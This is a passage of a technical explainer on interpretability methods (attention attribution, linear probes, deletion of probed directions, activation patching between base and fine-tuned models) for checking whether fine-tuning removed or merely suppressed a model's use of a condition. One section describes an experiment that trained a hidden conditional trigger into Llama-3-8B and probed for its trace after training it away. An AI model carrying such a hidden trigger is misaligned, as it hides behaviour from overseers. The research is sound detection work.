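In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the change in the output when they removed it. They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with removal, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also found very different attention weights that produced almost the same prediction, and argued that the original weights therefore couldn't explain that prediction.

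Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the second argument. The parts of the network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so replacing the weights by hand for one sentence doesn't produce a model that would ever compute those weights itself. Another possible explanation also doesn't make the first one false. And some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one news dataset, giving every word equal weight lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

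Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the learned attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On a diabetes diagnosis task, it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. Attention had evidently picked out useful words. However, they accepted the evidence that attention weights correlate poorly with the effect of removing words, which is the part of the dispute that matters for testing a condition.

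The correlation is poor partly because a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. Transformers also mix information between tokens, so a "clinician" tag can influence the answer even if the answer's tokens give it little attention.

More recent work makes attention more useful by calibrating it against removals. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat the weights from each *attention head*, one of several attention units that work in parallel in each layer, as a separate piece of evidence. Their method, AT2, scores a part of the prompt as a weighted sum over heads:

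score = Σ θ_h × (attention from the answer to that part in head h)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients θ_h by removing random parts of many prompts and fitting the scores to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. Scoring a new prompt then requires no removals. They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that run new removals for every prompt, with a fraction of the computation, while a plain average over heads can be quite inaccurate. Fine-tuning may change what a head does, so a tester should relearn the coefficients for the fine-tuned model.

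### Scores that predict removals

Researchers commonly validate such scores with the *linear datamodeling score*. They delete random sets of passages, sum the attribution scores of the remaining passages, and compute the rank correlation between those sums and the answer's actual probability. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran this test with three language models on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news articles. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of random removals, scored between 0.77 and 0.97. TokenShapley, which uses hidden activations, scored between 0.11 and 0.56. ContextCite has an advantage because it is fitted to the same kind of removal that the test uses, but its scores clearly predict the effect of removing text.

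Accurately predicting the effect of removing an input doesn't solve the redundancy problem. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B several relevant passages per question and used the TracLLM method to find the most important one. That passage alone recovered 86 percent of the accuracy gained from the full set, but removing it lost only 25 percent of the gain. The other passages could evidently substitute for it, much as x substitutes for c in the first row of the earlier table.

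A model can also answer from memory instead of using a passage. To test this, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from another. They compared each attribution method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, using an overlap measure that gives most weight to the top places. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, and the lowest scores were close to the roughly 0.32 expected from two random rankings of six passages. The methods also couldn't reliably identify which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The best one labelled 52 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

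Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. For someone testing whether the output depends on the condition, a lower score may be correct, since the model no longer needs the passage. A lower score doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to use a passage. A passage containing an invented fact would test that ability, because the model couldn't answer from memory. The experiment also lacks a control in which the models are fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the change may not come from learning the passages' content.

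Classifying a model's activations can give a different answer from removing text from its input. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to judge whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When either source alone was enough, the classifier attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the context, although removing the context should often leave such answers unchanged.

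### Using attribution to plan other tests

Swapping one tag for another takes two runs per question, so there is little reason to replace that test with attribution. Attribution saves more runs when the condition is long. Removing each sentence of a 200-sentence document takes 200 runs, while one backward pass gives a rough score for every sentence. A tester can screen thousands of prompts this way, find those where the condition's score fell most after fine-tuning, and run swaps on them. The swaps should also include a random sample of the other prompts, because effects that cancel can produce a low score.

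A tester comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version needs to use the same prompts, baseline and answer text for both. Otherwise the attribution scores may differ only because they were computed for different answers.

Gradient scores also depend on whether the output is measured as a probability or as log-odds. The gradient of a probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is near 0 or 1. For a patient's question, this factor is 0.09 in the base assistant and 0.0017 in the invented assistant that a tag-blind reward pushed toward plain answers. A gradient score based on probability would therefore be about fifty times smaller in the second assistant, even though the tag contributes as much to the log-odds in both.

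Attributing the log-odds avoids this. With the other tag as the baseline, the tag's score is the log-odds gap, which is the same for both of those assistants. The push toward plain answers doesn't appear in any word's score, because it comes from the weights and affects both tags equally. Attribution can therefore show that the tag still has influence, but not what is overriding it. As with a failed swap, a score near zero could mean either suppression or deletion.

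Attribution can also suggest where to intervene inside the model. Testers can compute gradients with respect to hidden activations as well as inputs, which quickly approximates activation patching at many places at once. If an attention head's score for the tag drops sharply after fine-tuning, they can disable that head in the base model, or copy its base-model activations into the fine-tuned model, and see whether the answer changes.

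## Is the condition still represented inside the model?

When swapping the condition has no effect on the output, the condition may still affect the model's hidden activations. The simplest way to look for it is a *linear probe*. The tester runs the model on prompts with known tags, leaves its weights alone, and saves the hidden activations h from one layer at one token. The probe has a weight for each number in h, plus a constant b, and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

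q(clinician | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Training adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct tags. The tester then counts how often the probe picks the correct tag on new prompts. If the two tags are equally common, guessing is correct 50 percent of the time.

A probe can easily get a high score because the tag is in the prompt. At the tag's own token, the probe only has to distinguish the word "clinician" from the word "patient", which would work even in a model that had never used the tag. In principle, the tag can also be recovered from later activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the hidden states therefore determine the whole prompt, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

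A more useful test is whether a probe can easily read the condition at the point where the model needs it. For the medical assistant, that is the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. If a probe finds the tag there in the base model but not in the reward-trained model, attention may no longer be carrying it there. If the probe finds it in both models, the failure probably occurs after the tag reaches that token. Even then, the pathway could still count as deleted, because a model that never learned to use the tag may also carry it to the last token.

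The tester can also probe for something the model has to compute from the condition, provided that the probe can't compute it on its own. Suppose the assistant should give exact doses only when the tag is "clinician" and the question is about a prescription drug. The prompt doesn't specify whether the answer should contain a dose, but a linear probe could compute this by adding two readable facts, the tag and the type of drug. So the tester needs a rule that no weighted sum of the separate facts can reproduce.

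### A trigger learned and then trained away

Olli Järviniemi built such a rule in *An experiment on hidden cognition* (2024). Each prompt listed a user's details and asked for a short explanation of a topic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to include "surprise" or a related word only if the details met these conditions:

| User | Condition for the trigger |
|---|---|
| Employed man | Has a doctorate |
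| Man who is not employed | Is married |
| Woman with a premium account | Has a secure connection |
| Woman without a premium account | Is not 45 years old |

Being employed helps a man who has a doctorate but is unmarried, and hurts one who is married but has no doctorate. No single weight on employment can do both, so a linear probe can't reproduce the rule from the separate details.

Järviniemi first trained the model on 100,000 examples, after which it got all but 57 of 4,096 test prompts right. He then trained it to give normal explanations whether or not the trigger was present. At each stage, he fitted linear probes to the activations at the first token of the assistant's turn, using 1,000 prompts for fitting and 500 more for testing.

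| Stage | Trigger behaviour | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | Absent | 74% |
| After learning the trigger | About 99% correct | 100% |
| After about 200 normal examples | Almost gone | About 90% |
| After 10,000 normal examples | Almost gone | About 85% |

The 74 percent baseline is well above chance because some of the details correlate with the trigger. Given the frequencies Järviniemi reports, guessing the trigger from gender alone would score about 65 percent, and a probe could detect gender perfectly at several layers of the original model.

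The final accuracy of 85 percent is 11 points above the baseline, a gap too large to be explained by having only 500 test prompts. The model evidently kept some trace of what it had learned, even after 50 times as much training as it took to remove the behaviour. But Järviniemi found it unclear what a probe accuracy of 90 percent means. The probe could be right 90 percent of the time for every kind of user, or always right for three of the four kinds and only slightly better than chance for the last. He also probed the individual details and branches of the rule, but the results were messy.

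He called the experiment "quite uninformative" and its design weak. In hindsight, he would have used made-up details, such as random ID numbers, because the model already processes age and gender in ways that complicate the baseline. He also trained the conditional behaviour in deliberately and tested only a fairly small model, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The experiment also lacks a control model that never learned the conditional behaviour. Fine-tuning the original model on the same 10,000 normal examples would show whether that training alone changes probe accuracy.

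Luo and colleagues had a clearer scale for their grammar experiment. They took a sequence, replaced one grammar rule with a dropped rule of the same meaning, and compared the model's hidden activations before and after the change. They took these from the second-to-last token, where the model predicts the last one. If ĥ is the list of d activations after standardising each number, and x′ is the altered sequence, the similarity is the average over many sequences of:

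(1/d) ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)

A similarity of 1 means the model treats the two rules as equivalent. Replacing the original symbol with one of a different meaning gave a lower reference point. The similarity stayed close to 1 long after the model had stopped producing the dropped rules. When it fell, the model's predictions from contexts containing those rules got worse at about the same time, so the representation had still been useful for prediction. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, made the model lose the representation sooner. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented that loss.

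In Järviniemi's experiment, by contrast, probe accuracy had already dropped by the time the behaviour disappeared. This may be because his second round of training kept showing the model the trigger and penalising its response. Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning data left out the dropped rules, so the model got no direct signal to change how it interpreted them. Reward training on prompts that still carry the audience tag is closer to Järviniemi's case.

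### Checking the probe itself

A probe's score needs a comparison, and each comparison tests a different explanation for it.

| Comparison | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same probe design on the base model | The information was readable before fine-tuning |
| Same probe design on an untrained network | The information is readable without any learning |
| Shuffled labels | The probe memorises its examples, or the test data overlap with them |
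| New questions | The probe has learned more than particular questions |
| New wording for the condition, such as "doctor" | The probe has learned more than the word "clinician" |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

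| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe performed barely better than the linear one on the real task, but it memorised random labels far more easily. Shrinking its hidden layer helped restrain it, while dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not work reliably.

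Selectivity also matters when comparing two sets of activations. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. The first layer's probes may be more accurate only because word identity is easier to read from that layer. A small change in probe accuracy after fine-tuning might likewise reflect a change in how easily the probe can identify individual words.

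Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't carry over directly to a tag with two values. Random labels for "clinician" and "patient" would either match the real labels, reverse them, or be the same for both, and a probe that can read the tag could learn any of these labelings. A better check is to test the probe on unseen questions, with both versions of each question kept on the same side of the split. If a probe trained on shuffled tags still scores clearly above 50 percent, something is wrong with the split.

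Shuffling labels can also check whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the shuffled controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. For the medical assistant, a tester could shuffle tags among questions on the same topic.

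*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't contain anything that helps with random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs more bits, even if it ends up equally accurate.

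### Accurate probes that track something else

A probe can pass ordinary held-out tests by detecting something that usually accompanies its target. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) showed this with robot models in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*. They trained linear readouts, which work like probes but predict a number, to estimate how far a drawer or faucet had opened. In ordinary recordings, the robot's arm moves with the drawer, so a readout can do well by tracking the arm.

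They then created images in which the two varied separately, combining six drawer positions with four arm positions in each of 12 scenes. They did the same for the faucet. The *gain* measures how far the estimate moves when the object moves and the arm stays put:

gain = change in the estimate / change in the true position

A perfect readout has a gain of 1.

| Object and model | Error, ordinary recordings | Error, controlled images | Gain |
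|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer, OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 |
| Faucet, SmolVLA | 0.08 rad | 0.67 rad | 0.02 |
| Faucet, OpenVLA | 0.06 rad | 0.65 rad | 0.05 |

On the controlled images, the drawer readouts did worse than always guessing the middle of the range, which would give an error of about 51 mm.

The controlled images show combinations that rarely or never occur in training, such as an open drawer with the arm still in its starting position, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the error. The features also contained information that the readouts had not used. Kim and colleagues compared readouts trained on 36 ordinary images with readouts trained on 36 controlled images showing the same object positions. Training on the controlled images lowered the error on new controlled images and brought the gain closer to 1, but raised the error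 on ordinary recordings.

For a mug that could move freely, the readout's error on ordinary recordings was already 128 mm, so the pattern of low ordinary error and weak response did not appear. In a stove task, a robot policy often succeeded even though the readout responded weakly. A weak readout therefore doesn't show that the policy lacks the information.

The same thing could happen with the medical assistant if the tester trains a probe on logged conversations, where clinicians word their questions differently from patients. The probe might learn to detect the wording instead of the tag. The tester can include each question in the training data twice, once with each tag, then check whether the probe's output changes when only the tag changes.

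### Removing what the probe reads

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the model barely uses, like the requested target in the robot policies mentioned earlier. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by removing it from the activations and checking whether the output changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by training a linear probe and deleting the direction it used. If ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, the deletion is:

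h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

They trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to the model's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

The model was BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers in each hidden activation. With the words visible in the input, it predicted about 94 percent of them correctly before any deletion.

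| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

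Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much deletion hurt those predictions. Elazar and colleagues point out that phrase boundaries may still matter in earlier layers. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, deleting phrase-end information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.2 percent.

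The grammatical relation result is hard to interpret because deleting 738 of 768 directions removes nearly everything, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. To check whether deletion had removed more than the intended property, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for that property and retrained its final part. Accuracy recovered to 92.7 percent for detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the grammatical relation deletion had probably removed other information too.

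Deletion can also remove too little. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) criticises the common shortcut of deleting only one direction. Suppose the activations store a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second. The model's output gets worse if it uses the first number and stays the same if it uses the second, but neither result shows how the model would perform without y.

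Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on simple sequence tasks. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe was almost always as accurate as the original. On two of the three tasks, that deletion removed at most 4.9 percent of the networks' above-chance accuracy. Deleting directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, removed between 78 and 98 percent of it in nine of ten cases, while random deletions removed no more than 4 percent. A tester who deleted only one direction would have wrongly concluded that the networks didn't need the information.

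Jiang also argues that a large drop after deleting one direction is no evidence of whether the model needs the property. That is right if the question is whether the model could work without it, but for a conditional pathway the tester mainly wants to know whether the model uses the condition at all. If matched random deletions don't cause a similar drop, the large drop is some evidence that it does, although the deleted direction may also carry other information.

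In the medical assistant, deleting the tag's directions is more informative before reward training than after it. Deletion should close most of the base model's 80-point gap, but after reward training the gap is only 4 points, so deletion can't shrink it much further. The tester would have to strengthen the tag's representation instead and see whether the gap widens again.

### When erasing and pushing disagree

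In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tried both on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The prompts described fictional worlds that contradicted common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The description acts as the condition, and common sense can override it.

Linear probes were trained at the last prompt token on questions that agreed with common sense, then tested on 80 that didn't. The probes recovered the answer that fitted the description at least 96.9 percent of the time in all eight models, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 52.5 percent of the time. The probes also beat probes trained on shuffled labels by 30 to 36 points.

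Ding and Zhang looked for the direction in the hidden activations that carried the answer. They paired each commonsense question with a version that swapped cause and effect, and found the main direction in which the activations differed. Erasing this direction near the end of Qwen2.5-7B removed 96 percent of the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the two versions, while erasing a random direction changed almost nothing. But pushing the activations along the main direction raised accuracy by at most 2.5 points, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

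These results are compatible because erasing was scored on the full output probabilities, while pushing was scored on whether the final answer became correct. A push could have shifted the probabilities without changing the answer. Erasing the direction was also bound to make the outputs more alike, because the direction came from the differences between the paired activations and was removed close to the output. LEACE, a method designed to erase all the information a linear probe could use to predict the label, removed only 22 percent of the divergence. Much of the 96 percent may therefore come from other differences between the paired questions.

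Ding and Zhang admit that their main probe may partly read the format of the question, and they rely on stricter test items to rule this out. But the 14-billion-parameter model they tested also answered those items correctly, so those items don't demonstrate a gap between what the model represents and what it outputs. Changing the answer format provides better evidence. On the questions that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 26 percent when asked for yes or no, but 99 percent when it chose between two labelled options. The model could evidently use the description, and something about the yes-or-no format interfered. All eight models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether tuning caused the problem.

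Pushing can fail for a simpler reason if the tester pushes along the probe's own weights. Suppose a signal s appears in the activations mixed with noise n:

h = (s + 20n, n)

Suppose a model's activations are (s + 20n, n), where s is the condition and n is noise. A probe with weights (1, −20) recovers s exactly, because the second activation cancels the noise in the first. But when s changes, the activations move along (1, 0), which is almost at right angles to the probe's weights (cosine 0.05). *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) found cosines of 0.03 to 0.06 in a test of whether post-training had suppressed an ability or removed it, and pushing along the probe's weights had no effect. A tester should therefore also push along the direction in which the activations move when the condition changes.

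### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe can miss information that is present. If a property is true when exactly one of two numbers in the activations is 1, and false when both or neither are, no weighted sum of the two classifies all four cases correctly. The information may also be at another layer or token. One of Jiang's networks kept solving its task after repeated deletion had reduced newly trained linear probes to near-chance accuracy, so the information it needed must have survived in a form the probes couldn't detect or in a place where they weren't tested.

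Whether a test finds the answer inside the model can depend on the probing method and the layer. Ding and Zhang also tried reading the answer from middle layers by passing their activations straight through the model's output layer. This scored 50 to 58 percent, close to chance, while trained probes exceeded 91 percent at two layers chosen in advance. When they applied their probes to a second set of causal questions, accuracy was 84 to 91 percent at layer 24 but 51 to 61 percent at layer 16. A tester who had looked only at layer 16 might have concluded that the model didn't represent the answer.

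A more flexible probe is less likely to miss the tag, but finding the tag is then less informative because the probe may do the computation itself. If the hidden states uniquely determine the whole prompt, a powerful enough probe could always recover the tag. It is more informative to train the same simple probe separately on the base and fine-tuned models, using the same prompts, at every layer. Reusing the base model's probe isn't enough, because the fine-tuned model may represent the tag along a different direction, which a new probe would find.

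## Where inside the model does the condition's influence stop?

*Activation patching* can show where the condition's influence stops. The tester copies activations from a run with one condition into a run with another and checks whether the output shifts toward that of the first run. Repeating this at each layer traces the condition's influence through the network. Patching tests for use more directly than a probe, which can find the condition at a layer where the model doesn't use it.

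### Copying activations between two runs

For the medical assistant, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run a question with the tag "clinician" and save the hidden activations at every layer and token. This run is the *donor*.
2. Run the same question with the tag "patient" and record the output. This run is the *recipient*.
3. Run the patient prompt again, but at one layer and one token replace the activations with the donor's. The later layers then compute as usual.
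4. Work out how much of the difference between the two outputs the patch transferred:

share = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

In the base assistant, the log-odds of a technical answer are +2.2 for a clinician and −2.2 for a patient, a gap of 4.4. If a patch raises the patient's figure to +1.1, it closes 3.3 of that gap, so the share is 3.3 / 4.4, or 0.75. A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means the recipient now behaves like the donor.

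In the first layers, only the tag's own token holds information about the tag, so patching that token should transfer the tag's full effect, while patching the last token should transfer none of it. This reverses once attention has carried the information to the last token. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports such a shift in a task where the model had to restate sentences like "the linguist will see the student" in the passive. The best place to patch to switch the model's answer between "linguist" and "actor" moved from the subject of the sentence in early layers to the final token in late layers.

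Testing every place separately is slow. With 32 layers and 100 tokens, it takes 3,200 runs for each pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* estimates all of the effects from one backward pass, by multiplying the difference in activations by the gradient of the output measure m:

change in m ≈ (h_donor − h_recipient) · ∂m/∂h

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* patches two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, at each layer of the part that produces movements, just after attention has brought in information from the instruction. It measures the effect with the model's training loss, so a large effect means that corrupted language made the predicted movement worse. The loss doesn't show whether the arm moved toward the object named in the new instruction.

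### Matched prompts and the choice of measure

The two prompts should differ only in the condition, and their tokens should line up. If "clinician" takes two tokens and "patient" takes one, every later token is off by one place and the patch copies activations to the wrong word. Image pairs should be matched just as carefully. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of pictures in which two objects swap sides, asks which side one of them is on, and compares the log-probabilities of "left" and "right". If a model splits an object's name into several tokens, the last token represents the object.

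A tester could instead replace activations with zeros or random noise. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer activations from a second real prompt because the model actually produces these values. They also point out that the second prompt largely defines what the test measures. Patching from a "patient" run shows where the model distinguishes patients from clinicians, while using a run with a random word in the tag field also picks up the model's response to a meaningless tag.

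Mueller and colleagues measure the output by the difference between two answers' *logits*, the scores that the last layer produces before they become probabilities. When only two answers are possible, this difference is the log-odds. The choice of measure matters most for partial effects. A patch that moves the base assistant's log-odds from −2.2 to −1.1 transfers 25 percent of the log-odds gap but only 19 percent of the probability gap. If the model always gives the likelier answer, the patch changes no answers, so a tester who counts changed answers would miss its effect at that layer.

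The tester also has to choose which tokens to patch. The usual choice for language models is the last token, which can fail badly for images. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures such as a blue banana, matched with an ordinary yellow one. Patching the last token changed only 2 to 10 percent of the outputs. Patching all the text tokens changed 0 to 2 percent across nine models, while patching only the image tokens produced nearly all of the effect of patching every token.

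Patching every token at one layer is bound to reproduce the donor's answer, since the later layers have no other input, so the informative comparison is between patching only the image tokens and patching only the text tokens. This comparison does not establish the paper's conclusion that text tokens carry no causal information about the choice between the picture and prior knowledge. After a text patch, the later layers could still attend to the unpatched image tokens and read the original colour again, which would undo the patch even if the text tokens had been carrying the colour.

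### Sufficient routes and necessary ones

If patching activations from the clinician run into one place in the patient run changes the answer, the signal at that place is *sufficient* to change it. To test whether a place is *necessary*, the tester starts from a clinician run that gives the technical answer and overwrites only that place, using activations from the patient run or from a scrambled prompt. If the technical answer disappears, that place was necessary.

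The two tests can disagree when more than one part of the model carries the tag. Suppose two attention heads carry it. If either head is enough, inserting one head's output from the clinician run into the patient run transfers the whole effect, but overwriting one head in the clinician run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, inserting one does nothing, but overwriting one destroys the behaviour. A tester who ran only one of the tests could therefore miss both heads.

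Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used both kinds of patch to study how Llama-7B keeps track of objects in boxes. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with "Box F contains the". To find the heads involved, they inserted activations from scrambled problems and looked for drops in the probability of the correct object. Pruning left 72 heads, which matched the full model's accuracy of 66 percent when all other heads were held at their average output. Random sets of the same size scored about zero.

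They then worked out what some of the heads carried by designing patches whose predicted result depended on what was carried. In one pair, the donor prompt asked about the third box in its list and the recipient asked about the first box in a different list. If a head carried the name of the donor's object, the recipient should give that name. If it carried the position, the recipient should name the third object in its own list. Most of the heads in two groups fit the second prediction. A tester could similarly separate the medical assistant's tag from its consequences by checking whether a patch carries only a particular technical word or carries "clinician", which should affect any later choice that depends on the audience.

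### When both conditions give the same answer

Patching is less useful when a model has lost the condition, because calculating the share involves dividing by donor − recipient. If the fine-tuned model gives the same output under both conditions, this difference is zero and the share is undefined. If the difference is small, the share is unreliable. In the reward-trained assistant, the log-odds are −1.99 for clinicians and −2.44 for patients, a gap of 0.45. A patch that shifted the log-odds by 0.2 for reasons unrelated to the tag would change the share by 0.44, compared with 0.05 in the base model.

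Averaging per-question shares makes this worse, because the questions with the smallest gaps produce the most extreme shares. Averaging the numerators and denominators separately before dividing helps. But even a precise share describes only the small effect that remains after fine-tuning, which may take a different route through the model from the effect that disappeared.

Researchers who study working mechanisms avoid the problem by selecting models that do the task well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) includes only model-task pairs with at least 75 percent accuracy. That is sensible for their purpose, but a similar rule would exclude the models that concern us here.

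A measure without a denominator can hide the same problem. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a 2026 study of robot models, inserted visual activations into runs with an empty instruction and got almost the same movements as in the donor runs (cosine similarity 0.999). It concludes that vision dominates language. But the robots succeeded about as often with an empty instruction as with the right one, so their movements may have been very similar before the patch. In some models, the image activations also contain information about the instruction, because attention lets the instruction affect how the model processes the image, as the masking experiment on π0.5 showed. The visual patch could therefore have transferred that information too.

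The study also copied activations from one task into another, and this failed in every one of more than 528 pairs. It attributes the failures to the models storing movements tied to a particular scene. If so, the failures are little evidence about whether the instruction still has influence, because the donor and recipient tasks differed in more than the instruction.

A tester should check the log-odds before giving up on ordinary patching. The log-odds gap is still 4.4 in the assistant that a tag-blind reward pushed toward plain answers. Patching works there as well as in the base model, and it should show the tag's signal reaching the output, where the push toward plain answers outweighs it.

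### Patching between the base and fine-tuned models

When the log-odds gap has also collapsed, the tester can take the donor activations from the base model. Prakash and colleagues introduced this technique as *cross-model activation patching*. The tester runs both models on the same prompt and replaces one model's activations with the other's at the same place.

Placing activations from the base model into the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned model's later layers still respond to the condition. Placing activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether the fine-tuned model's earlier layers still encode the condition in a form that the base model can use.

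A single transplant can change the output for reasons unrelated to the tag, such as a general shift toward the base model's style. This cancels if the tester does each transplant under both tags and takes the difference. Let T(h) be the log-odds of a technical answer when activations h replace the fine-tuned model's own at a given layer, and let B(h) be the same for the base model. The activations h_B(c) and h_T(c) come from the base and fine-tuned models under condition c, and G is the base model's normal gap between the two conditions, here 4.4. Then:

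response of later layers = [T(h_B(c₁)) − T(h_B(c₂))] / G

signal from earlier layers = [B(h_T(c₁)) − B(h_T(c₂))] / G

The denominator is now large because the base model uses the tag. If the tester copies every token's activations after layer 20, the first test amounts to running a hybrid with the base model's first 20 layers and the fine-tuned model's remaining ones. The second test runs the opposite hybrid. In the reward-trained assistant, where the overall gap has shrunk to a tenth, the results could look like this:

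| Response of later layers | Signal from earlier layers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | About 0.1 | The loss occurs in the first 20 layers |
| About 0.1 | About 1 | The loss occurs after layer 20 |
| About 0.3 | About 0.3 | Each part passes on a third of the signal, and together they pass on a tenth |
| About 0 | About 0 | Both parts are damaged, or the two models represent the tag differently |

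Moving the boundary through the layers narrows down where the tag's influence stops. If the later layers' response jumps from 0.1 to 1 when the boundary moves from layer 13 to layer 16, fine-tuning probably damaged those three layers' ability to pass on the tag's information.

A high response to a transplant deep in the network is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model can still use the tag. After the last layer, the transplanted activations already contain the base model's answer, and almost any model with the same output layer would produce it. With an early transplant, the fine-tuned model's own layers must still turn the tag into a choice of style.

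The same issue affects how to read the original experiment. Two versions of Llama-7B with extra training on arithmetic tracked the boxes with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for Llama-7B itself. To explain the improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the tuned models into the base model, one group of heads at a time. Copying the group that fetches the object's name raised the base model to the tuned models' level. But these heads write the answer directly, so copying them partly gives the base model the answer. Copying a group that passes along the object's position also produced a substantial gain. This is better evidence that the base model's later layers could use an improved signal, because they still had to look up the object.

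In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to get a task wrong. The model normally completes "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca", but they fine-tuned it on sentences that ended with the repeated name. After five passes through the data, the average logit difference in favour of the right name had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. They then copied each head's attention weights from the fine-tuned model into the original. The largest effects came from the heads that the original model had used for the task and a few others.

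So fine-tuning had mostly altered the existing route instead of creating a new one that bypassed it. But the altered heads now favoured the wrong name, which is closer to reversing the response to a condition than to ignoring the condition. Attention weights determine only where a head attends, and a head can attend to the right place and still fail because of what it outputs.

### Do the two models share a representation?

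Both tests assume that the same activation values represent the same information in both models. If fine-tuning changed which direction in the activations encodes the tag, each model could still represent the tag perfectly, but neither could use the other's encoding. Prakash and colleagues note that their models could have used completely different directions or scales, and they found it interesting that the transplants worked at all. Models that start from the same weights and train only briefly are likely to remain compatible, but this is less certain after long reward training.

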